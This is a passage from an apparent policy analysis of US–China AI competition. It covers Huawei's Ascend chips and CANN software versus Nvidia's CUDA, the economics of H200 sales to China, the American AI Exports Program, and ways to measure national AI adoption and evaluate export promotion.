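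Custom kernels need the most work. *Migrating Triton Operators from GPUs*, a guide for kernels written in the language Triton, gives an example with an array of about 1.07 billion numbers. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer can divide the array into blocks of 2,048 numbers and launch 524,288 copies of the kernel, one for each block. Ascend normally accepts no more than 65,535 copies, so the programmer can use blocks of 32,768 numbers instead, which need only 32,768 copies.

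But larger blocks can cause a second error. The guide's error message lists about 197 kilobytes of available on-chip memory. A block of 32,768 four-byte numbers takes up 131 kilobytes, so a kernel that has to hold two blocks at once runs out of memory. The programmer then has to add a loop that processes each block in smaller pieces. The work is conceptually simple, but a laboratory with many custom kernels has to repeat it for each one and check that the answers are still right.

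Wrong answers are worse than crashes because a team may not notice them for days. Chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and these small discrepancies can build up over a long training run. The *train debug guide* for Huawei's MindStudio tools lists the symptoms: a loss (the measure of training error) that doesn't match the reference run, sudden spikes, and results that are no longer valid numbers.

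A program can also be correct but slow, and MindStudio's *fused operator api replacement example* shows developers how to replace standard PyTorch calls with versions made for Ascend. Each replacement ties the program more closely to Huawei. A team that has made them throughout its code would have to undo much of that work to return to Nvidia, so the difficulty of switching that once kept developers on CUDA gradually starts to keep them on CANN.

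### DeepSeek's attempts to train on Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but that they still could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is the best single piece of evidence that CUDA mattered, because DeepSeek had skilled engineers, Huawei's direct help and a political reason to succeed.

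Later attempts went better, though most accounts come from people with a reason to praise the result. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government announced a post-training run on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts an already trained model and usually needs much less computing than the original training. Huawei also said DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller model. Neither case shows that Ascend chips can handle the whole training of a leading model.

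DeepSeek's next model, V5, could show that, but nobody has reported that it is finished, and reports differ on how far along it is. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources on 3 November. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) also describes a plan for 2027. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times later in November says DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend. DeepSeek may have begun with trial runs and scheduled the main run for 2027, which would fit all three reports.

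V5 also matters because Huawei would learn from it. Nvidia's software improves partly because leading laboratories push it to its limits and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for CANN, and may share more with Huawei than closed American laboratories share with Nvidia. This feedback is the best reason to believe that chip sales would keep CANN weak, because DeepSeek would have less need to find faults in Huawei's software if it could buy enough H200s.

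Chinese laboratories have kept using Nvidia hardware even without legal sales. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Epoch AI finds that the laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Engineers evidently prefer CUDA, as Huang maintained. But they were already using it on smuggled and rented chips, so legal sales would have increased their dependence less than advocates of selling chips assume.

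### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Nvidia once had about 95 percent of the Chinese market, according to its CEO, Jensen Huang. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share fell to about 40 percent in 2025 and would fall to around 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Huang blames American policy, which he says has "largely backfired" (BGR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*).

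American controls explain much of the early decline, but Washington began allowing H200 sales at the end of 2025. By then, the Chinese government was already discouraging purchases. In the summer of 2025, it pressed companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September, its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for another such chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says*. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips alongside it, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

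Beijing has since let in limited numbers of H200s. It reportedly approved purchases of 400,000 in January 2026 but told companies to buy only when necessary, and one source said the terms were too restrictive for companies to place orders. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

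On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue.

The companies would buy far more if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards for more than $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that export rules still allow, and the companies want it mainly for running models. Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for.

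Chinese companies and the Chinese government therefore want different things, and the argument for selling works only where the companies get their way. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That now looks less likely, because when Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing still held most of them back for a year while its companies were short of computing power. Beijing could be waiting for an even better offer, but a desire for independence from American chips is a simpler explanation.

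Changes in US export policy give China a reason to be cautious about relying on American chips. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, reversed that decision within months, and approved H200 sales that December. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told NDTV Profit that China would do better to accept the drawbacks now than to rely on technology that the United States could restrict "upon a whim".

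### Whether Huawei lacks software or chips

Huawei sells the chips it makes and still falls far short of demand, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. It planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. If Huawei could make as many chips as it wanted, weak software would limit its sales instead, and selling Nvidia chips might then protect CUDA by leaving Huawei's chips unsold.

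McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's total output by multiplying the number of chips each makes by their rated performance. He used two scenarios for Huawei. In the higher one, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but the total computing power of those chips falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent. In the lower one, Huawei makes half as many chips as that each year, and their total computing power is 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

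Epoch AI uses a different model, based on the supply of memory chips. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is again just under 4 percent. The two analyses agree partly because both start from the companies' published specifications. Rhodium Group's upper estimate for 2027 is far higher, but it counts processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, rather than finished chips.

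Memory is the tightest limit. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through that year.

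Better software would make each chip more useful. According to McGuire's article, DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's comparable chip, although its rated performance is 80 percent as high. The 910C therefore delivered three quarters of its rated performance. If CANN caused the entire shortfall, perfect software would raise Huawei's useful output by roughly a third, from about 2.9 to 3.8 percent of Nvidia's.

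Some of the shortfall probably comes from hardware, so the gain might be smaller. But an average hides failures such as R2, where training on the chips produced no finished model. Software may determine whether Chinese companies can train a leading model on Ascend, but the number of such models they can train and the number of people who can use them depend on chip production. For the next few years, the shortage of chips seems to hold Huawei back more than software does.

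If some Chinese companies bought H200s in these conditions, others would buy most of the Ascend chips they passed up, so the H200s would add to China's total computing power. The sale could still change who uses Ascend. If DeepSeek moved to H200s and a provincial telecoms company took its place, Huawei would get the same revenue but less useful bug reports.

### How much delay would justify a sale

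If all 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong entered the mainland, they would add 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 9.5 billion TPP, since an H200 has the same peak performance as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. That is 68 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's output in 2026, or roughly eight months of production. If Ascend chips deliver only three quarters of their rated performance, the H200s would match closer to eleven months of production.

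The figure of 600,000 chips is doubtful. According to CNA's figures, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or about $37,500 a chip. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost over $22 billion, but Nvidia reported licensed sales of $2.4 billion for the latest quarter. Either most of the chips reached Hong Kong outside those licensed sales or in a different quarter, or the sources overstated the number.

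The benefit to the United States would come from slowing CANN down. A delay costs China something because its Ascend chips go on working below their potential. The sale breaks even when that loss equals the computing power the H200s provide:

delay in years = (H200s sold × years of use) ÷ (share of performance lost × Ascend fleet)

The main case rests on these assumptions:

- The H200s work for four years and add to China's supply without displacing any Ascend chips.
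- China's Ascend chips have a combined rated performance of 2 million H100-equivalents, a little over two years of output at the 2026 rate, and this stays constant.
- Mature software would recover the full 25 percent that they lose.

The required delay is then (600,000 × 4) ÷ (0.25 × 2,000,000), or 4.8 years.

| Change to the main case | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years |
| 200,000 H200s | 1.6 years |
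| 3 million H200s, McGuire's scenario | 24 years |
| Ascend loses 50 percent of its performance | 2.4 years |
| The Ascend fleet equals 15 million H100s | About 8 months |

A delay of nearly five years is hard to believe. DeepSeek and Huawei published their Ascend tools nine months after Washington approved H200 sales, so the offer of American chips had not stopped the work. This is limited evidence, because few of the chips had arrived. But China pays for substitutes and restricts imports whether or not the United States sells it chips. If half of the work on CANN would continue at the same pace regardless, sales would have to slow the other half enough to cause the entire delay.

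The smaller sale is the most favourable realistic case. According to CNA, Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. This split would keep the most demanding work on CUDA and deprive Huawei of the customers from whom it could learn most about training. That could conceivably delay CANN's training software by 1.6 years. But American controls aim above all to hinder the training of leading models, and in the calculation an hour of training is worth no more than an hour of answering chatbot questions.

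The calculation also leaves out leverage. If Chinese companies depended heavily on CUDA, Washington could threaten to stop future sales, and that threat might be useful even if the sales did not delay CANN's development. But chips already sold would keep working, so the leverage would depend mainly on buyers' expected need for more American chips, which Beijing's restrictions limit. The calculation also counts the H200 as equal to the H100, although the H200 has faster memory. This understates what China would gain, and so understates the case against a sale.

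### Renting chips instead of selling them

Chinese companies have also used CUDA on rented Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Renting creates much the same dependence on CUDA as buying, since the engineers write the same code. But an operator can end a rental, while a delivered chip works until it breaks. A government that wants to exploit this dependence later should therefore prefer renting to selling, if it can supervise the operators.

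The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres closed much of this route. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", according to Hindustan Times. Rented chips were often newer and faster than the H200, so the rule denies China more computing power than a ban on H200s alone would. It also gives Chinese laboratories a stronger reason to make Ascend work. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks losing American technology could speed up China's own chip development but doesn't expect quick results.

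Opponents of sales say this incentive matters little because Beijing has already decided not to depend on American technology. Selling chips to preserve dependence can work only if the buyer's government tolerates that dependence. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders believe they "cannot" depend on the democratic world's technologies. Kuiken supports controls, but the chips waiting in Hong Kong are evidence for his view.

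### From Chinese developers to the rest of the world

The claim about the rest of the world depends partly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek tunes its models for Ascend first, companies in other countries might find that the models run best on Huawei's hardware. Huang wants American technology to support Chinese open models, most likely to prevent this.

For now, such a company would struggle to buy the hardware. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the computing power of all the Ascend chips made that year, even using his higher estimate of Ascend production. He found no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Whatever happens to CANN, developers abroad will mostly stay on American chips for the next few years because Huawei has so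 few chips to export.

Large sales could also hurt American cloud companies abroad. McGuire warns that Chinese cloud companies with plenty of H200s could build data centres in other countries and compete there with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers of the Chinese companies would still use CUDA, which would benefit Nvidia, but they would rent their computing from a Chinese company and might run Chinese models on it.

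Huawei's exports could become a serious concern around 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. It would then have chips to spare for export, and the quality of CANN would matter much more. With an Ascend fleet of about that size, a delay of only eight months would be enough to break even. By then, though, H200s sold in 2026 would be at the end of their useful lives, and Huawei would have had four more years to fix its software.

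## Promoting one country's AI stack abroad and measuring its adoption

Huawei will have few chips to export for several years, and the United States wants to use that time to sell its AI stack abroad. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has argued that American chips should be in use around the world before China can export its own, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*. Arthur's model of competing technologies supports moving early. But it is hard to tell whether promotion works, partly because published figures for the Chinese share of AI use range from 13 to 73 percent.

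### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. The government has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, in line with its change from "AI" to "SI". The order offers selected exporters loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"*.

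Companies apply in groups, called consortia, each led by an American company. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). In the first round, which ran from April to June 2026, every consortium had to offer five layers:

1. AI hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
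3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications, for example in health care or farming

The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package that consists mostly of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan might fall short, depending on how officials value American inputs. Falling short doesn't automatically disqualify a package.

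The rules on Chinese participation are stricter. No member, subcontractor or local partner may have its headquarters or majority owner in a "country of concern", a group that includes China. A consortium may use a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys and supports it, but not one from a Chinese developer. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for its own country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, a French company, supplying the model in a package for France.

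The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the department named 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead these consortia, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, with several leading more than one.

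American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages. The consortia can get faster reviews of export licences, introductions to foreign governments and priority referrals to federal lenders, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The call for proposals does not guarantee them a licence, a loan or a customer.

A second route opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a single deal. They need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that they qualify for the same kinds of support.

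The lenders have large sums available, but they also fund energy, mining and transport. The Export-Import Bank can have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and had lent about $34.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that this bank and the government's development lender can together commit about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Even if a year's lending all went to AI, it would equal about 8 percent of that. The loans can therefore help buyers whom private lenders consider too risky, but they are too small to determine the direction of the whole industry.

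On the day Commerce named the consortia, BIS released the rule extending chip licensing to Brazil and Indonesia, two countries that IFP had recommended as priorities for promotion. Faster licence review is worth more in a country where more sales need a licence. The rule exempts American-headquartered companies, so Microsoft could equip its own data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could. IFP prefers such American-run cloud services because the operator can check customers and cut them off. IFP acknowledges that many governments fear depending on operators with that power.

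### Deals that would have happened anyway

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government has left its main strategic choices to whichever companies apply. The government may therefore put its effort into deals that the industry would make without help. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. GPPi adds that officials could claim such deals as political victories.

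Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to ask whether the customer is serious, whether the country is hedging between Washington and Beijing, and whether the product would be hard to abandon later. They admit that deals needing government help are also the ones most likely to lack a sustainable business case.

In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, with strong support from the American and Kenyan governments. According to IFP, construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, in part because too few customers wanted the capacity.

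Supporters of the programme such as IFP reasonably argue in reply that a loan guarantee or insurance against war and expropriation can decide a contested sale, especially when the competitor is a Chinese company with state backing. Help that only speeds up a deal can also be useful, since an early sale may influence later buyers. But the programme has been slow, taking almost 16 months to get from the executive order to the first list of consortia.

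The criticism applies most to the first round, in which applicants did not have to name a buyer or submit letters of intent. Winter-Levy and Tawil credit the government with asking for evidence of buyer interest and a business plan in the second round. Favouritism remains a risk in both rounds because officials have wide discretion. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* is supportive but acknowledges that American export promotion has a "checkered record".

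The programme is also unlikely to affect which chatbot most people use. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) find that China conducts AI diplomacy with more countries than the United States does, and starts earlier, but they doubt that embassies influence everyday users much. They think diplomacy may matter for government partnerships and large corporate deals, which are the sales this programme is meant to support.

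### Measures against the Chinese stack

Washington also tries to discourage the use of Chinese products. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. The warning relies on General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, which bars people from knowingly handling items made or supplied in breach of the rules, including by using, financing or servicing them. BIS believes Huawei probably designed these chips with American software or had them made on American equipment without the necessary licence.

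BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the policy, so a multinational company could face legal trouble in one country for obeying the other.

The warning probably works best on companies with American business to lose, such as a bank that needs dollars. A Chinese state company can ignore it. Rhodium Group's account of Huawei's failed attempts to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia suggests that fear of an American reaction deters buyers. But Huawei also had few chips to spare, and nobody has separated the effect of that shortage from the effect of fear. The legal argument will weaken if China learns to make such chips without American tools, because there may then have been no breach of the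 EAR.

The first limits on Chinese models applied to government devices. Texas, New York and Australia's federal government banned DeepSeek from theirs in early 2025. Such bans make most sense for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to servers in China. An agency that runs the open weights on its own machines sends nothing to China, though it may still worry about censored answers or hidden flaws.

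According to GPPi, Washington has also recently debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a restriction would affect far more people and be hard to define. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* reports that Cursor, an American coding-tool maker, built a release on Kimi 2.5, a model from China's Moonshot. A customer who bought Cursor's product could have used a Chinese model without knowing. The Exports Program's rule on open-weight models has the same gap, since it refers to the developer and does not address American models built on Chinese ones.

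A domestic ban would also do little to limit the use of China's stack in third countries. Developers in Jakarta could still download Qwen for free, while their American competitors would pay more for another model.

### What China offers

China's most successful AI export is Alibaba's Qwen, which is free to download. Alibaba earns nothing directly from these downloads, but foreign users can get the model without a salesman, licence or loan. They can also adapt their copy and keep it even if relations with China deteriorate. Being able to keep the model became a stronger selling point after the June 2026 letters about Anthropic's models.

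For someone who wants only a free model, an American package of chips, cloud and applications is a poor substitute. The closest American equivalents are open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron.

China also sells complete "AI in a box" systems, which customers can install on their own premises. IFP found that companies sell the vast majority of them inside China. One system, from Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek, has nearly 70 foreign destinations listed, but IFP could not tell whether any had been sold abroad. Each machine holds 16 chips, so one sale to each of 70 countries would come to 1,120 chips, compared with the roughly 11 million AI chips that IFP estimates American companies supplied in 2025.

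Some of these systems contain American hardware. IFP concludes from the memory capacity in one Alibaba product's specifications that the product uses Nvidia's H20. Other sellers on Huawei's online marketplace openly advertise H20 machines.

Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Existing customers there could buy AI systems once Huawei has more chips. For now, China competes abroad mainly with models.

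### Ways to count adoption

No single number can describe how widely people use one country's stack, because most users combine products from several countries. A company in Nairobi might rent Nvidia chips from Amazon and use PyTorch to run Qwen, a Chinese model, on them. That company would correctly count as a user of American technology in data on cloud spending and of Chinese technology in data on model downloads.

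| Measure | What it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens routed | Pieces of text that models process through one service | It misses direct contracts and privately run models; long automated jobs weigh heavily |
| Model downloads | Requests for a model's files | Automated tests inflate it, while one download can serve a million people |
| Derivative models | Published models that developers adapted from another | It misses private adaptations and includes some spam |
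| Framework contributions | Changes that a project accepts, by contributor's employer | A small fix counts as much as a major feature |
| Cloud spending | Payments to cloud companies | Cheap products look unimportant and free ones disappear |
| National surveys | Answers from a sample of people or companies | Respondents may not know which model an application uses |

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best public figures on downloads, covering about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times, which put China's share at about 56 percent. Rhodium Group's figure of 41 percent for 2025 covers a different period and probably a different set of models.

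Qwen accounts for more than four fifths of the Chinese total, largely because of its small models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese laboratories combined. Small models need little computing power and are popular in automated tests, so their download counts overstate how much they are used.

Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size at the same point after release. On that measure, the American models GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. So although China leads in downloads, some large American models are in strong demand.

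Derivative models are better evidence of commitment, because someone who adapts a model has put work into it. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, again almost entirely because of Qwen. In research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Researchers often need to inspect or retrain a model, so they probably favour open weights more than businesses do.

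Contributions to frameworks are harder to interpret. When Huawei's engineers improve PyTorch's support for Ascend chips, they increase the number of Chinese contributors to an American-founded project but also make Nvidia's chips easier to replace. A useful measure would count changes that support a particular chip separately from those that help all users. It would also include which chips new projects run on, since a developer can use PyTorch for years without contributing to it.

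IFP reports that in 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centres outside the United States, and directly operated more than a quarter of those centres. Investment does not guarantee use, however, as the Kenyan project shows.

A survey could fill some of the gaps at moderate cost. If the share of a country's companies using a Chinese model rose from 20 to 25 percent in a year, a government would need to survey about 1,100 randomly chosen companies in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The questions should go to technical staff, who are more likely to know what their software runs on.

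### Chinese models on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of the model-routing service OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyses more than 100 trillion tokens. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese open-weight models handled 13 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in an average week. Their share started as low as 1.2 percent and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. The study is the original source of these figures, which cover only OpenRouter, though people often cite them as if they covered the whole world.

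The South China Morning Post (2025) reported the last figure as nearly 30 percent of "total global use" of AI, but it covers only one platform in the best weeks of the year. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) cites an estimate from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese companies' share of the global market rose from about 1 to 15 percent in a year. Those numbers are close enough to OpenRouter's that they may come from the same source.

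Later figures are much higher, partly because they use different denominators. Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's data on the ten most popular open models each month. Critics of the June 2026 letters cite a figure of about 61 percent, which covers only the top models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a Bloomberg figure for American companies, and Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) gives one for the entire platform.

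| Period | Chinese share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| The same | 49% | Tokens that open-weight models handled |
| January 2026 | 73% | Tokens of the ten most used open-weight models |
| 2026 | About 61% | Tokens of the top models, open or closed |
| July 2026 | About 60% | Tokens that American companies used |
| Mid-2026 | More than 60% | All tokens on OpenRouter |

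The first two rows use the same data from the same year. Chinese open-weight models had 13.0 percent of all tokens and other countries' open-weight models had 13.7 percent, so the Chinese share of open-weight use was 13.0 ÷ 26.7, or 49 percent. Leaving out closed models, most of which are American, nearly quadruples the Chinese share.

Lists of top models can also distort the comparison by leaving out usage of lower-ranked models. Yicai Global's list for one week in March 2026 had nine models, and the American ones came from Anthropic and Google, so developers' use of OpenAI's models that week counted as zero. A company whose customers use many different versions can drop off such a list while serving more people than a company with one popular model.

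However, the Chinese share did grow in 2026. The first and last rows both measure it against all tokens on OpenRouter, and it more than quadrupled between them. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, also puts the Chinese share above 50 percent by July and says most of the rise came after March.

Usage on OpenRouter may still be a poor guide to usage elsewhere. Its customers are mainly developers who want to switch easily between models and are quick to try a cheap new one. Its data don't include a bank's use of OpenAI models through a direct contract, or someone's use of ChatGPT on a phone. If OpenRouter handled 2 percent of the world's AI use, and Chinese models had 60 percent of that but only 10 percent of the rest, their share of the total would be 11 percent.

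Tokens also differ in price and purpose. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models spread. If a Chinese token costs a tenth as much as an American one, Chinese models with 60 percent of tokens would receive only 13 percent of spending. Aubakirova and colleagues report that in 2025 roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use on the platform, while programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of Anthropic's.

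The right measure of adoption depends on the policy's aim. A government that wants to deny a rival revenue should look at spending. One that worries about what developers learn to build with should look at token usage and derivative models, and should track the same customers over time. Otherwise it may mistake new, price-conscious customers for existing customers who switched.

### Judging whether a programme caused a change

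If the American share of new AI contracts in Indonesia rises after diplomats begin promoting the packages there, the programme may be the cause, but so may a better American model or a shortage of Huawei chips. To separate these causes, an evaluator needs a baseline from before the promotion and data from similar countries where the packages were not promoted.

The estimated effect is the change in the promoted countries minus the change in the comparison countries. If the American share rises from 40 to 52 percent in the promoted countries and from 42 to 50 percent in the comparison countries, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points, because the share in the promoted countries would probably have risen by 8 points without the programme. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, so the evaluator should check whether they did so in earlier years.

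Good comparison countries will be hard to find because the government offers its AI stack worldwide and officials will focus on places where a sale looks likely. Commerce could solve much of this problem by listing 20 suitable countries, starting active promotion in ten chosen at random, and adding the other ten a year later. The delay would reduce promotion very little, because Commerce has too few diplomats to run a serious campaign everywhere at once.

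Companies may also have held back deals in 2026 until they knew whether they would get federal help. If so, sales would have dipped before the November announcement and jumped afterwards, making the programme look more effective than it was. A baseline from before the executive order of July 2025 would avoid that problem.

The effect of help on a single deal is the deal's value multiplied by the increase in its chance of happening. If a $500 million data centre had a 70 percent chance without help and 90 percent with it, the help added $100 million in expected exports. Nobody can observe the 70 percent directly, but an evaluator can look for signs of it, such as a refusal from private lenders, a rival Chinese offer, or a plan that the company had approved before it applied for help.

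IFP suggests a simpler method, crediting the programme with a share of a project's computing power equal to the government's share of the financing. This stops officials from claiming all of a $10 billion data centre after putting in one dollar. But it would still give them credit for a loan that a private lender was willing to make, and almost none for a small insurance policy that made the whole deal possible. IFP recommends refining the method with the frameworks that development banks use, which also consider whether help made a project happen sooner or improved its design.

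The same caution applies to high ratios of exports to spending. According to audited agency data cited by IFP, each dollar the US Trade and Development Agency spent in 2024 generated $231 in American exports. That ratio doesn't show how many of the exports would have happened anyway. If 99 percent would have, the agency generated $2.31 in exports per dollar spent, and if all of them would have, it generated none.

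A new sale may also displace another American one. While advanced chips are scarce, chips sold to a buyer in Brazil through the programme may be diverted from an order from Japan. Total American exports would then stay the same, although the sale might still keep Huawei out of Brazil. An evaluator should therefore ask what the buyer would have chosen otherwise. If it would have chosen another American supplier, the programme has only moved business between companies.

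The number of contracts signed is a weak measure of success, even when the programme caused them. IFP recommends recording how long a data centre takes to open, how much of its capacity customers use, and whether they renew. Renewals are especially informative because a customer who renews without a new subsidy has probably found the product worth its price.

Evaluators could also compare the selected consortia with the unsuccessful applicants, since 45 of the 78 applications were not among the first 33 consortia. If Commerce had scored every application, evaluators could compare companies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, which would have been much alike. But the call for proposals rules out a fixed scoring formula, so there is no pass mark. Commerce could still have its reviewers score applications privately in the next round, even if the Secretary could overrule them.

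## Deciding how much emphasis to move from chips to ecosystems

A government that promotes its AI stack abroad still has to decide which chips its rivals may buy. It could deny them as much computing power as possible, sell them chips and compete for their developers, or deny them chips while promoting its stack in other countries. People disagree about these options mostly because they disagree about how soon AI will change the balance of power.

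### Three policies and their advocates

The first argument for keeping the emphasis on chips is the size of the American lead. In 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, while the United States would produce 6.89 million. With a gap that large, China cannot quickly replace the chips it is denied. Chips are also scarce everywhere. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that any chip Nvidia sold to China since 2022 would otherwise have gone to another customer, usually an American one. Sales to Chinese labs would therefore help them while leaving fewer chips for American labs.

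McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, takes this view, and so do many members of Congress. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills that would preserve the American advantage in computing power. Among them, the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip exports.

Others would loosen chip controls and compete for customers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that American companies need worldwide sales to pay for their next products, and that bans give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. ITIF would still bar sales to the Chinese military. It would also keep the controls on chipmaking machines, which it considers much easier to control than chips. Michael Daugherty, a technology executive writing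 in RealClearMarkets, adds that many military systems depend more on smaller, specialised models than on the hardware used to train frontier models. If he is right, a ban on commercial sales denies a military little that it needs.

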